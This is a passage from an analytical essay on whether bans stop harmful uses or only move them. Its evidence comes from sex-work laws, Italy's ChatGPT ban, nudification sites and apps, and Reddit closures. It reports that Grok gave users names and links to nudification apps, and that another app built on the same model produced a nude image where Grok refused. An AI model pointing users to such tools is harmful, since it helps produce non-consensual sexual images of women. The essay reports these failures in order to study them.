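A figure of 0.73, taken at face value, means about 27% of the ads on the two sites did not come back. The share of the whole market that stopped, *s*, must be smaller, because other sites already carried some of the ads. If the two sites had carried 60% of all ads (an invented figure), *s* would be 0.6 × 0.27, or about 16%. A 19% rise in the harm from each remaining use would then cancel the gain.

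### Buyers who wait and buyers who travel

Northern Ireland made it a crime to buy sex in 2015. According to research that Shah reviews, transactions and prices both fell at first. This suggests that demand dropped, because prices should have risen if sellers had left instead. But the market then began to recover, and three years after the ban there was little evidence of reduced demand. The rebound resembles the Indonesian one, and a plausible reason for it is that buyers learned they were unlikely to be caught.

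Some buyers also go abroad. Shah describes a study of four countries that banned buying sex in different years. It found that each ban led to more registered tourist visits to Thailand and the Philippines. The staggered dates help rule out a general boom in Asian holidays as the cause. The study counted visits, not purchases, and doesn't show what share of buyers travelled. But a national survey would count a man who now buys sex only in Bangkok as having stopped, even though the ban has moved the risk to women in another country.

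Rhode Island's experience suggests that bans can reduce the amount of sex sold, even though the Backpage evidence points the other way. After a court decision decriminalised indoor prostitution there in 2003, the indoor market grew, advertising increased and prices fell. Some of the extra advertising may have come from existing sellers who no longer needed to hide, but the falling prices suggest that more people were selling. If so, the old ban had been keeping some people out of the trade. The Rhode Island decision also changed whether the work itself was a crime, whereas Backpage's closure removed a place to advertise it.

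### Why street crime often moves less

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in physical places, and their findings are more favourable to bans. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical measures to prevent crime, such as cameras and better lighting. Crime appeared to have moved in 26% of the 574 tests for displacement in these evaluations. In 27%, crime fell in places or at times that the measure had not covered, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the two, the amount of crime that moved nearby was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

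Later reviews of police crackdowns on small areas reached much the same conclusion. One experiment is especially relevant because it included street prostitution. Weisburd and colleagues (2006) had observers watch two areas of Jersey City where police had cracked down, one known for prostitution and the other for drugs, and the streets around them. Prostitution and drug dealing did not simply move to the surrounding streets, which tended to improve too.

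The most likely reason for the contrast with Backpage is that moving is harder on the street than online. A woman who works on a particular street has regular clients there and knows which doorways are safe, but she may have neither advantage three blocks away. When Backpage closed, its users could find a replacement with a web search. Google searches for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site" rose at least fourfold in late April 2018, and nearly all the surviving sites that Zeng and colleagues tracked appeared in the top 20 results. The sites also looked and worked much like the old ones, with ads sorted by city.

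However, most of the criminological evaluations looked for the same crimes in nearby places, so they would have missed a seller who left the street and began to advertise online. Their estimates of displacement are probably somewhat too low even for physical crime, and they are a poor guide to software, which people can replace in minutes.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. The company restored access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns.

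Some people in Italy looked for a way around the ChatGPT ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports a sharp jump in Google searches about VPNs on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban. The increase faded over the next three days, as it would if people had found a VPN and stopped searching. Google gives search volume on a relative scale, so the jump doesn't show how many people searched. Use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's location, barely changed overall. But the number of people entering it through "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9% over the week.

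Researchers have also tried to determine whether people lost access by measuring the output of programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. If everyone had got around the ban, output should have changed little after the first few days. Estimates of the change differ widely.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* | Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code* |
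|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before the ban and the first two after | Four working days before and four after | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Main measure | Whether a developer released software that day | Whether a developer did any productive work that day | How many contributions a developer made each week |
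| Result during the ban | Releases down about 50%, then a recovery | No clear overall change | Contributions down 6.4% |

The 50% figure attracted attention but rests on a rare event. Only about 2.4% of the developers in that comparison released software on a given day, and the fall appeared only among those who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. In the 2024 paper, which replaced the earlier one and used a much larger sample, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers became about 10% *more* likely to produce something in the first two days. They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these developers faulty code that took time to fix, or had distracted them.

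Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, whose output fell by 15.2%. They argue that the results disagree mainly because a few days are too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, testing and feedback. This can't be the full explanation, because they got similar results when they looked only at the first week of the ban. The studies also differ in what they measure, which countries they compare with Italy and how they define experience. The longer study is the better guide to a lasting ban, but nobody has explained why the studies found opposite results for beginners.

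If the 6.4% fall is real, many developers didn't fully replace what they lost. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether they had switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that stayed available. Output fell about as much in languages that Copilot fully supported as in those it didn't, so there was no sign of a mass switch.

Their check for VPN use is less convincing. They argue that VPNs can't have affected the first week's results because few people would have set one up by then. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day of that week. If many developers got around the ban, the loss for those who didn't must have been larger than 6.4%.

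A ban like Italy's on ChatGPT would probably stop far less use today. In April 2023 ChatGPT had few rivals that ordinary Italians could use, and its users might reasonably have expected it to return soon. Someone who lost access to one chatbot now could switch to another company's the same day. OpenAI also enforced the Italian ban itself, while a nudification company in Belize has little reason to enforce a ban on its own service.

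### Laws against nudification

Governments have passed several kinds of law against sexual deepfakes, and many of them do not touch the tools at all.

| Place | What the law covers | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Sharing an intimate image, including a deepfake, without consent | January 2024 |
| England and Wales | Creating such an image or asking someone else to | February 2026 |
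| England and Wales | Making or supplying a nudification tool | June 2026 |
| European Union | Marketing tools that are intended for non-consensual sexual images or lack adequate safeguards against them | December 2026 |
| United States (federal) | Publishing such an image; platforms must also remove reported images within 48 hours | May 2025; the removal duty since May 2026 |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting a sexually explicit deepfake without consent | September 2024 |

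The American *Take It Down Act* punishes people who post nonconsensual intimate images and puts duties on the platforms where the images appear, but someone who makes such an image and keeps it private does not commit the Act's main offence. Australia's federal offence has a similar gap, though the government said in September 2025 that it would also act against the tools used to make these images. That November, after a warning from Australia's online safety regulator, a British company behind several popular nudification services blocked Australian visitors. Australians could still reach such services by using a VPN or trying another company's site.

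These dates limit what the available traffic figures can show, because most of the figures are from before June 2026, when England and Wales became the first jurisdiction in the table to ban the tools themselves. A good test would compare British visits to these sites before and after that month with visits from countries where the law did not change.

### The traffic to nudification sites

*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, is the fullest survey of the market so far. It found 181 websites where a user could upload a photograph of a real person and get a sexual image or video. Together they averaged 40.1 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, though people who used more than one site were counted more than once. On 1 April, almost two months after creating such images became a crime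 in England and Wales, 163 of the sites were still accessible from the UK.

Traffic is harder to compare over time. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers. The newer total is two-thirds higher, but it covers more than five times as many sites, including face-swapping and general image tools.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, followed ten of the top nudification sites and found that their traffic rose by only 4% in the six months to October 2025, to just over 10 million visits. The ten most-visited sites that Mantzarlis tested as the EU ban began had drawn more than 38 million visits in October 2026. The two lists may contain different sites, so the market may not have nearly quadrupled, but a large fall would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

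A single site's traffic can be especially misleading. ClothOff, one of the best-known services, had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025 and a gain of more than 990,000 visits a month. If ClothOff was one of Indicator's ten, and their combined traffic grew by only about 400,000, the other nine must have lost traffic overall. ClothOff may have grown mostly by drawing users from its rivals. A regulator that shut ClothOff down would likewise learn very little from its lost traffic about how many people had stopped using such services.

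### How the sites kept their customers

Nudification companies have adapted to each obstacle separately. Lakatos reviewed 85 of their sites for Indicator and found that some had shut down under pressure from platforms, courts and regulators, but that the industry as a whole was resilient.

Meta forbids ads for these tools, and the companies behind them used to state openly what they sold. Working for Graphika, Patane tracked their marketing between August 2025 and March 2026 and found, in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, that the wording had become vaguer. Ads on Facebook promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos next to pictures of women partly covered by black boxes or emojis. Some links led to "cloaked" pages, which show an innocent website to automated checkers and the real one to people.

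On X, a network of about 45,000 accounts, probably automated, posted more than 74,000 messages promoting a single service in 11 months. Other promoters planted documents full of search terms on the websites of universities and government agencies, because search engines tend to rank those sites higher. Many of these promoters probably work on commission. One service says it has paid its partners $2.6 million, a figure that Patane could not verify.

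Sites have also changed how they take payment. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced what look to customers like ordinary card payments on some sites through intermediaries that convert the money into cryptocurrency, so the card company may never learn what the payment was for. Some sites accept Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site with over a million monthly visitors uses a public Google form to recruit "dealers", who take payments through their own accounts on apps such as Venmo and Revolut and pass the money on. Each workaround adds to a site's expenses, but prices remain low, at about $1 an image on some services, and most sites offer a few free attempts.

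The companies also prepare for being shut down. The institute examined 28 sites closely and found among them at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator. If one address goes down, the operator can send visitors to another. Telegram bots that undress people in photographs often list a backup bot in their descriptions.

How much would it help to cut off the ways in? For the ten biggest sites, the institute estimated where visits came from:

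| Source of visits | Share |
|---|---|
| Typing the address or using a bookmark | 52.5% |
| Search engines | 25% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display ads | 2.7% |

On these figures, removing every ad and social media post would directly affect only about 6% of visits. The long-term effect should be larger, because many people who now type in the address must have first found it through an ad, a search or a link. Cutting off those routes would have little effect on regular users but could reduce the number of new ones.

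### Empty app stores

In early 2026, a phone's app store may have been the easiest place to get a nudification tool. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* tested the top ten results for each of several search terms, such as "nudify" and "undress", in Apple's and Google's stores. About 40% of the apps could show a woman nude or barely dressed. The stores also ran ads for such apps and suggested further search terms. After the investigators and Bloomberg News contacted the companies, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

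The Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran its own searches in March 2026 and still found many nudification apps. When it repeated the searches in June, it found none. Two companies had closed off a major way to get these apps within a few months, without a new law aimed at app stores.

Some of the use probably stopped. The Tech Transparency Project retested two apps that had produced nude images in January and found that they would now produce nothing more revealing than a person in a bikini. Users who wanted nude images would have had to find another tool, and some probably didn't bother.

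A search for nudification apps that returns nothing shows only that apps no longer advertise themselves in those words. Many are presented as something else, such as a romantic companion, according to a policy manager at AlgorithmWatch. Ordinary photo editors and face-swapping apps can also undress people in photos if their developers haven't blocked it. The investigators' figure of 483 million downloads for the apps they found includes many such general tools, so it greatly overstates how many people downloaded an app in order to undress someone, but it does suggest how many substitutes might already be on people's phones.

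### When Grok began to refuse

Grok, the chatbot built into X, is a useful case because its users made their requests in public. In late 2025 and early January 2026, many people replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress the women. Its maker, xAI, restricted image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against such edits on 14 January.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and the start of April 2026, most of them from late December to 11 January. Users still posted about 33,000 of these requests in February, when Grok appeared to have stopped complying, and about 15,000 in March. Most of the people who joined in during the craze evidently stopped asking. Some of the decline would have happened anyway as news coverage died down, but many of the requests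 look like casual use that a refusal can end.

Others kept looking for the apps. Patane found X users asking Grok which app had made a picture or which was best at it, and Grok answered with names and links. He could not tell whether these users wanted the tools or were secretly promoting them. The institute asked six chatbots, including Grok, for a list of such apps, and all six refused, so Grok's behaviour seems to have depended on how or where people asked.

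The Tech Transparency Project found that Grok's own apps refused to undress women in uploaded photographs, but Uncensored AI, a separate app that ran on xAI's technology, produced a topless image in response to a simple request. Its developer said he had not known this was possible and tightened the settings. A safeguard in one product may therefore move users to another product built on the same model, unless the company that hosts the model applies the same safeguard to every customer.

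### Closing the places where people share

Some site closures have affected the sharing of deepfakes more than their production. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for face-swapped pornographic videos, shut down in 2025. Indicator counted this as real progress against the spread of deepfakes but found that making them was as easy as ever. A man who posted videos there lost his audience, at least for a time, which matters to the women in the videos even if he kept making more.

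Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. These models are often small add-on files, made from a handful of photographs, that let a general image generator reproduce one person's face or body. Within two months, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The effect of one host's ban therefore depends mainly on whether other hosts accept what it removed.

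Neither closure changes much for people who run the models at home. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes users of the message board 4chan sharing step-by-step guides, downloading free software and generating images on their own computers. The commercial sites presumably attract so many visitors because most people don't want to make that effort.

### Therapy chatbots and companions

After Illinois banned AI therapy, the app Ash turned away new users in the state, but general chatbots stayed available. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats. A teenager who lost a character she talked to every night could give a false age, choose another companion app or ask a general chatbot to play the same part.

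These people probably differ from casual Grok users. A lonely 15-year-old may care much more about losing a companion character than someone who tried to undress a stranger during a craze cares about losing that tool, and she has probably told the character things that make it hard to replace. Her attachment could make her more likely to give up, since no other app has the same character, or it could make her search harder for something similar.

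A fall in the banned app's user numbers doesn't show whether people stopped or moved to another app. OpenAI could compare how often people in Illinois and in neighbouring states talk to ChatGPT about their mental health, before and after the law took effect. If these conversations rose faster in Illinois, some of the banned use had probably moved to ChatGPT. For teenagers, it would be better to survey the same people anonymously every few months about which AI companions they use, because companies can't count teenagers who lie about their age.

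### What makes displacement large or small

Whether a ban stops a use or moves it seems to depend heavily on how many channels close at once. Zeng and colleagues point to research on online piracy, where closing or blocking one or two large sites mostly sent people to other sites. When authorities disrupted enough sites together, some people gave up piracy and paid for films instead. Similarly, studies of online drug markets found that shutting one or two big marketplaces dispersed the trade, while action against many individual sellers reduced sales without a matching rise elsewhere.

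This is a reason to expect little from closing nudification sites one at a time. If a regulator removes the most popular site each month, its users only have to switch to another site each time. If it removes 50 at once and search engines drop the replacements as they appear, a user may have to try several dead links before finding one that works. Zeng and colleagues suggest internet providers block illegal sites in bulk, since blocking also works on sites abroad. They admit that nobody knows whether this would work for sex advertising.

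Closing many of the sites at once is more realistic than their number implies, because they share suppliers. The American company Cloudflare delivers or protects 104 of the 181 sites in the institute's survey, though nothing suggests that it knows what they do. If it dropped them all in one week, more than half the market would need a new supplier. The institute warns that the sites could find one quickly, so other suppliers would have to refuse them too.

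A legal substitute also helps a ban stop a use, but only if it meets the same demand. People who stopped pirating films could watch the same films legally, and an employee who loses a public chatbot can use an approved one for the same report. A man who wants a nude picture of a particular colleague may lose interest, but he has no legal substitute because she hasn't consented to any such picture.

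Displacement depends on how determined the remaining users are. Casual users tend to leave first, so a ban can look very successful in its first months. Those who remain have more reason to find the new sites, and they can then tell others. The Northern Irish market for paid sex took about three years to recover, even though buyers there have to meet a stranger in person. A nudification site can rebuild its audience much faster, so a fall in EU traffic in early 2027 would be weak evidence of success unless it lasted.

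## Whether the uses that remain do more harm

After a ban, the average harm per remaining use (*m* in the earlier formula) can rise because riskier people remain or because conditions get worse. A sex worker watching for police may get into a client's car before she can judge whether he is drunk. She may also choose a darker street, where fewer passers-by would hear her. An employee who uses a chatbot secretly can't ask a colleague to check its answer. A teenager who leaves a large companion app for a small one may find it has no moderators.

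Negative selection alone can't increase total harm if the cautious people's uses end. But when cautious sellers leave a market, their customers may buy from others instead. Suppose 1,000 sales of sex are split evenly between cautious sellers, who pass on an infection in 5% of sales, and careless ones, who do so in 15%. That makes 100 infections. If a ban drives out the cautious sellers and all their customers go to the careless ones, the same 1,000 sales lead to 150 infections.

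Something similar could happen with software, because the companies that obey a ban may also be the more careful ones. When the therapy app Ash turned away new users in Illinois, those users could have gone to any competitor willing to ignore the law.

A government can improve conditions while keeping a ban, for instance by continuing to hand out condoms, but it can't easily bring back the cautious people the ban has deterred. Researchers can tell the two causes apart by following the same people over time. If those people suffer more harm than before, their conditions have probably worsened.

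### Policing and danger in 40 studies

The largest body of evidence on conditions comes from a 2018 review by Platt and colleagues, which covered 40 quantitative and 94 qualitative studies. The review pooled results when several quantitative studies had measured the same outcome. It compared sex workers who had experienced repressive policing, such as arrests, raids or extortion, with those who had not.

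The review gives its results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25 (20 divided by 80). An odds ratio of 3 means the odds are three times as high in one group as in the other, but not that the event is three times as common. The last column of the table shows the difference, using an invented rate of 20% for sex workers who had not experienced repressive policing.

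| Outcome | People in the pooled studies | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Rate with repressive policing, if the rate without it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or sexual violence | 5,204 | 2.99 | 1.96 to 4.57 | 43% |
| HIV or another sexually transmitted infection | 12,506 | 1.87 | 1.60 to 2.19 | 32% |
| Sex without a condom | 9,447 | 1.42 | 1.03 to 1.94 | 26% |

The infection studies had closely matching results, but the size of the link varied a good deal across the violence studies. Police officers committed some of the violence, which makes a link with repressive policing less surprising. For violence by clients alone, the odds ratio was 2.71.

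These figures compare people whom the police had treated harshly with people they had left alone, usually under the same law, so they show the danger of enforcement to those it reaches. None of them can be used as *m*, because they don't compare a place with a ban to a place without one. No quantitative study in the review isolated the effect of a purchase ban or of decriminalisation.

All the studies were also observational, and 30 of the 40 collected data at one point in time instead of following people. Police may arrest the women who were already in the most danger, such as those who work on the street or inject drugs. About half of the studies adjusted for such differences, but researchers can adjust only for what they measured.

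A few of the studies looked directly at rushed screening. In Uganda, 37% of 400 women had hurried their negotiations with clients because police were around, and their odds of violence from clients were 1.6 times those of the other women. In Canada, women who had moved away from main streets because of the police had about twice the odds of violence from clients.

Another Canadian case is closer to a purchase ban. In 2013 a new police guideline prioritized sex workers' safety, but officers kept arresting clients. After the change, women's odds of rushing negotiations because of the police were 1.7 times as high. A second study of the guideline found no clear change in violence, with an odds ratio of 1.09 and a confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.04. Arresting only clients may still make sellers hurry, but these studies can't show whether women were hurt more often as a result.

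The review also contains a result that favours a ban. After South Korea closed brothels under a law against buying and selling sex, the odds of syphilis among women in brothels were 71% lower in 2014 than in 2008. The comparison is weak, because Platt and colleagues date the law to 2005 but treat 2008 as the year before it took effect. A study of women in brothels would also miss anyone who had left to work somewhere riskier.

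### Testing women before and after a ban in East Java

The best evidence that a ban can worsen conditions comes from East Java, where the change in the law came as a surprise and researchers tested for infection themselves. In July 2014 the district government of Malang announced that it would close all the district's recognised brothels in November as a "birthday present" to the district. The women who lived and worked in these brothels had monthly health checks. Similar brothels in two neighbouring districts stayed open.

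Cameron, Seager and Shah (2020), in *Crimes Against Morality*, could study the closures because they had already interviewed 505 sex workers and 300 clients in the three districts for a planned experiment on savings. They had chosen Malang partly because nobody expected closures there. They collected vaginal swabs in September 2014, two months before the closures, and again a year later.

The closures raised the infection rate by 27.3 percentage points compared with places where the law had not changed. That was a 58% increase from the starting level, which implies a rise from about 47% to about 74%. The main reason was a shortage of condoms. When interviewers asked to see a condom, women at the closed brothels were over 50 percentage points less likely to produce one. Clients, questioned separately, reported a 61-point rise in sex without a condom.

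The main analysis uses 144 women interviewed both before and after the closures, so an influx of riskier newcomers can't explain the result. The trade continued at the old sites, more quietly and under threat of police raids, but the local health ministry had stopped providing regular health checks and free condoms. Some of the damage therefore came from withdrawing health services that a government could keep providing while still banning brothels.

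The study has weaknesses. It lost track of 31% of the women, although the share was about the same where brothels closed and where they stayed open. The closed brothels had also started with more condom use and less infection than the others, so the gap might have narrowed somewhat even without the closures. But neither problem seems likely to explain an increase this large.

If the infection rate is a fair measure of harm per sale, *m* was about 1.58, and the ban had to stop 37% of sales to keep total harm from rising. Cameron and colleagues used a model to project that five years later, with the market back to its old size, a man in the general population would be 22 to 59% more likely to catch an infection than if the brothels had stayed open. For women who did not sell sex, the projected increase was 14 to 48%. The researchers did not test the general population.

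The formula leaves out the harm of losing a banned activity's benefits. Women who gave up sex work because of the closures earned less than women who had left by choice. Children of women from the closed brothels had less money for school and were more likely to work. These losses would count against the ban even if every sale had stopped. An AI ban could do similar harm, for example to a blind programmer who obeys her employer's chatbot ban and can no longer read the diagrams she needs for her job.

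### Rhode Island without a ban

Lifting a ban may reduce harm, as it appears to have done in Rhode Island after a 2003 court decision on indoor prostitution. Cunningham and Shah (2014), in *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, compared the state with a weighted mix of other states. They estimated that from 2004 to 2009, while the indoor market was growing, Rhode Island had 39% fewer cases of gonorrhoea among women and 31% fewer reported rapes than it would have had without the decision. In a later review, Shah puts the falls at 40% and 31 to 34%.

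The researchers attribute the fall in gonorrhoea partly to negative selection in reverse. Lower-risk people entered the market once it was legal, so a client was less likely to meet someone from the small group who spread most infections. Conditions seem to have improved too, since sex without a condom became less common.

Lachapelle, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Decriminalization of Prostitution Reduce Rape and Sexually Transmitted Disease?*, dispute almost all of this. They point out that Rhode Island had removed indoor prostitution from its criminal code in 1980, so the period of legality lasted 29 years, not six. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because arrests fell and advertising grew after the 2003 decision, so something changed in practice even if indoor prostitution was already legal.

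Their point about rape is more damaging. The state recorded 39.3 rapes per 100,000 people in 2001, 36.9 in 2002, 49.9 in 2003 and 29.9 in 2004. The 2004 rate was 40% below the unusual peak in 2003, but only about 22% below the average of 2001 and 2002. Rape had also been trending downwards since 1999, which makes the remaining fall harder to credit to the judge.

Lachapelle and colleagues also found that chlamydia did not fall in those years. They only plotted trends, without comparing Rhode Island with similar states, so their finding doesn't rule out an effect. One of them is on the board of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against prostitution. Shah co-wrote the Rhode Island and East Java studies and the review that cites them.

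Another difficulty is that the improvements seem to have lasted after the state banned indoor prostitution again in 2009. If legality had caused them, the new ban should have reversed them. *Impacts of recriminalizing sex work*, a graduate thesis by Morgan, estimated that from 2009 to 2014 reported rape was still 26% lower than under the original ban, and gonorrhoea 44% lower. The benefits may have outlasted the policy, perhaps because sex workers kept their safer habits, but it is at least as likely that something else caused part of the fall.

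### Why a swab is better evidence than a police report

A change in the law can affect how many victims report rape as well as how many rapes happen. Suppose 1,000 rapes happen each year and victims report 10% of them. If a new law makes victims more confident and they report 12%, the police will record 120 rapes instead of 100. The law will seem to have increased rape by a fifth, even though the number of rapes is the same.

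In Rhode Island, sex workers who no longer feared arrest were probably more willing to go to the police, so actual rapes may have fallen by more than reported ones. The same reasoning lends some support to a Californian study that Shah reviews, in which reported rape fell by up to 28% where it became cheaper to open massage parlours that sold sex illegally. But these figures cover rapes of all women, most of whom don't sell sex, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous each sale is.

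Gonorrhoea figures don't depend on the police, but they still depend on how many people get tested, because health authorities count only diagnosed cases. The ban in Malang ended regular health checks, so a researcher relying on clinic records there might have seen recorded infections fall while actual infections rose steeply. Cameron and colleagues avoided this problem by testing women whether or not they had symptoms or wanted to see a doctor.

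Swabs can't measure violence, though, so researchers have to rely on confidential surveys. People may hold back in those too, but at least they aren't talking to someone who could arrest them.

### The retracted study of Sweden's ban

Police data can mislead badly when a whole country changes its law at once, as a dispute over Sweden shows. In March 2024 the economist Riccardo Ciacci claimed in the *Journal of Population Economics* that Sweden's ban on buying sex had increased rape by 44 to 62%. He used monthly police figures for each Swedish region from 1997 to 2014 and looked for a jump when the ban began.

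Three other economists, Adema, Folke and Rickne (2025), found the effect implausibly large. In *Re-Analysis of Ciacci, R. (2024)*, they noted that the number of reported rapes was flat around the time of the reform, and traced Ciacci's result to errors in the statistics and the computer code.

The main error lies in the separate adjustments that Ciacci's model made for each year and for each month of the year. The ban began on 1 January 1999, so the year alone determines whether it was in force, and the model could not separate the effect of the ban from the effects of the years. His software automatically dropped some of the adjustments to produce an estimate, including those for December and January. The critics argued that the supposed effect of the ban was then just the usual difference between those two months.

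The journal asked a committee of specialists to investigate. *Report of the Ad-hoc Scientific Committee on Ciacci* (Flores-Lagunes, 2024) found no misconduct but called the problem a "fundamental error" and concluded that the true estimate was probably smaller and less precise. One member, Scott Cunningham, co-wrote the Rhode Island study. His own research suggests that bans increase rape, so he had no obvious reason to be hostile to Ciacci's conclusion.

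The journal published a new analysis by Ciacci in March 2025 and then retracted the original paper that June, according to Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026). Ciacci still thinks the conclusion holds. He argues that a result is not wrong just because it depends on how the analyst sets up the model, and that the journal should have published both sides and let readers decide. His university cleared him of misconduct but criticised his work for not adequately controlling for other legal changes and for immigration, which he says he did address. It also objected to his model of male behaviour, in which men choose between a partner, prostitution and rape according to cost and risk.

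The critics have since examined the second paper too. In *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape*, Adema, Folke and Rickne (2026) report that neither paper shows an increase in rape once the analysis matches its written description. Folke wrote in a comment on the Retraction Watch article that correcting the second paper halves its estimates and leaves them statistically insignificant. Ciacci replied that the mistake was only in the description, and that the critics admit in their appendix that a correctly built model can produce large effects.

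The critics have the better case. If rape had risen by half, the monthly figures should show it, unless something else was lowering them at the same time. But a lack of evidence for an increase doesn't prove there was none. Adema points out that with a single nationwide reform, researchers have no control group and too little data to detect modest effects. Sweden's police figures therefore can't show whether the ban made women safer or less safe.

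There are similar doubts about another study that linked bans on buying sex to more rape. In an email published by Retraction Watch (2023), a reader complained that the study's data did not match the official figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and that some values seemed to be undisclosed estimates.

### Are the remaining clients more dangerous?

A law that punishes clients for buying sex should deter the men with the most to lose from exposure, such as a teacher with a family. It may have less effect on a man who doesn't care about his reputation or already has a criminal record. Lee and Persson's model of the sex trade likewise predicts that violent clients are more likely than others to keep buying sex.

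Della Giusta, Di Tommaso and colleagues (2021), in *Quashing demand or changing clients?*, tested this idea with two large British surveys of sexual behaviour, from 2000–2001 and 2010–2012. Between the two surveys, governments tightened the law on sex workers' clients. Since 2009, for example, it has been a crime in England and Wales to pay for sex with someone a third person has forced or deceived into it, even if the client did not know.

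Demand hardly changed between the two surveys. In both, about 4.6% of men aged 25 to 44 had paid for sex in the previous five years. Della Giusta and colleagues conclude that the clients had become riskier, because men who had paid several partners were more likely in the later survey to drink and to have started having sex young.

Their own figures are more mixed. Among men who had paid several partners, the share who had first had sex before 16 rose from 35% to 43%. But the share who drank moderately or heavily fell from 21% to 15%, and the share who had had unsafe sex in the past year fell from 27% to 11%. Drinking had become a better predictor of who bought sex because other men had cut down as well. Sex workers are affected by how much their clients drink, not by how those clients compare with other men, so judging by drinking and unsafe sex, they were safer in the later survey.

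So the British evidence for negative selection is weak. It has no control group, and it covers a decade in which much else changed. Neither survey included a question about whether clients had become more violent, which is what sex workers would most want to know.

*Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020), a study by a group of sex workers and their allies, did ask sex workers about violence. It surveyed 98 people who had sold sex online about what happened after Backpage closed and FOSTA passed. About a third reported more violence from clients, and almost three-quarters said their income had become less stable. The two may be connected, because poorer sex workers find it harder to turn away a client who worries them.

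The respondents were volunteers, and people hurt by the closure had more reason to take part. The survey also relied on their memories of how things had been before. Its results seem to conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues, who found no detectable effect on violence across US cities, but both could be right. Zeng and colleagues used official figures on rapes and killings, which cover all women and miss unreported assaults. Violence against sex workers could rise considerably without changing those totals much.

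### Online communities after a ban

Bans on internet forums are a closer comparison for AI than brothel closures, because users can move in a few clicks and their posts remain for researchers to count. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after the discussion site Reddit acted against them. One was for supporters of Donald Trump and the other for "incels", men who resent their lack of sexual relationships.

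The moves reduced the number of posts, users and newcomers in both communities. But the Trump supporters' language became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalisation. A smaller group can still do less damage in total. If posts fell by half and the abusive share rose by 30% (invented figures), the number of abusive posts would fall by 35%.

In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities at once. *The Great Ban* (Cima and colleagues, 2024) found that people who had used those communities and stayed on Reddit became slightly less toxic on average, but the toxicity of about 5% of them rose by more than 70%. If a few people cause most of the harm, a ban could improve the average user's behavior and still increase the total harm.

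These studies measure what people write, which is a poor guide to what they do offline. They are still stronger than anything available on AI in one respect, because the researchers could read what users wrote before and after the ban, while conversations with a chatbot are private.

### What safeguards imply for AI bans

No AI study appears to have measured harm per use before and after a ban. Researchers have instead compared the safeguards of different services, as the Tech Transparency Project did with Grok and another app built on xAI's technology.

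Comparisons like these show what a user could get after moving, but not who moves or what those people ask for. They still allow a rough calculation of how well a ban must work. Suppose 10% of the requests to a hosted service are harmful and it blocks 80% of those, so 2% of all requests end in harm. If a ban pushes users to a service that blocks nothing, 10% of their requests will end in harm, so *m* is 5. The ban then has to stop more than 80% of use to reduce harm.

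The two 80% figures match for a reason. If the old service blocks a share *b* of harmful requests and the new one blocks none, then:

*m* = 1/(1 − *b*), so the break-even point is *s* = 1 − 1/*m* = *b*

A ban on a service therefore reduces harm only if it stops a larger share of use than the share of harmful requests the service was already blocking (*b*). Any reduction in use helps when the service is a nudification site that blocks nothing, because *b* is zero, but a ban on a well-protected chatbot has to stop nearly all use.

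The rule assumes that the people who move make the same mix of requests as before. If mainly people with harmful intentions move, harm per use will be higher than the rule implies. But some of them would have left anyway after the old service refused them, so the ban did not cause all the harm they do elsewhere. The rule also overstates how much harm the old service prevented, because it counts every blocked request as a harm prevented and some of those requests would have come to nothing.

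People who keep using a banned tool may still use it carefully. After a workplace ban, the remaining users might include the staff who need AI most and check its answers as carefully as they can, along with some who paste in anything. Without data on individual users, we can't tell which group is larger.

An employer could find out whether the chatbot use that remains after a ban does more harm, without relying on staff to admit to it. It could take a random sample of finished reports from before and after the ban and have a specialist check them for invented facts and changed meanings. Comparing the results with those of a similar office that had no ban would help to separate the effect of the ban from improvements in the chatbots.

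Leaks of confidential data are harder to sample, because the evidence is on another company's computers. Fake sexual images are even harder to sample. A survey could ask randomly chosen women whether anyone has made such images of them, but many victims would not know. Researchers could count publicly posted images, but they would miss those that their makers now keep private.

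## Whether overseers learn less

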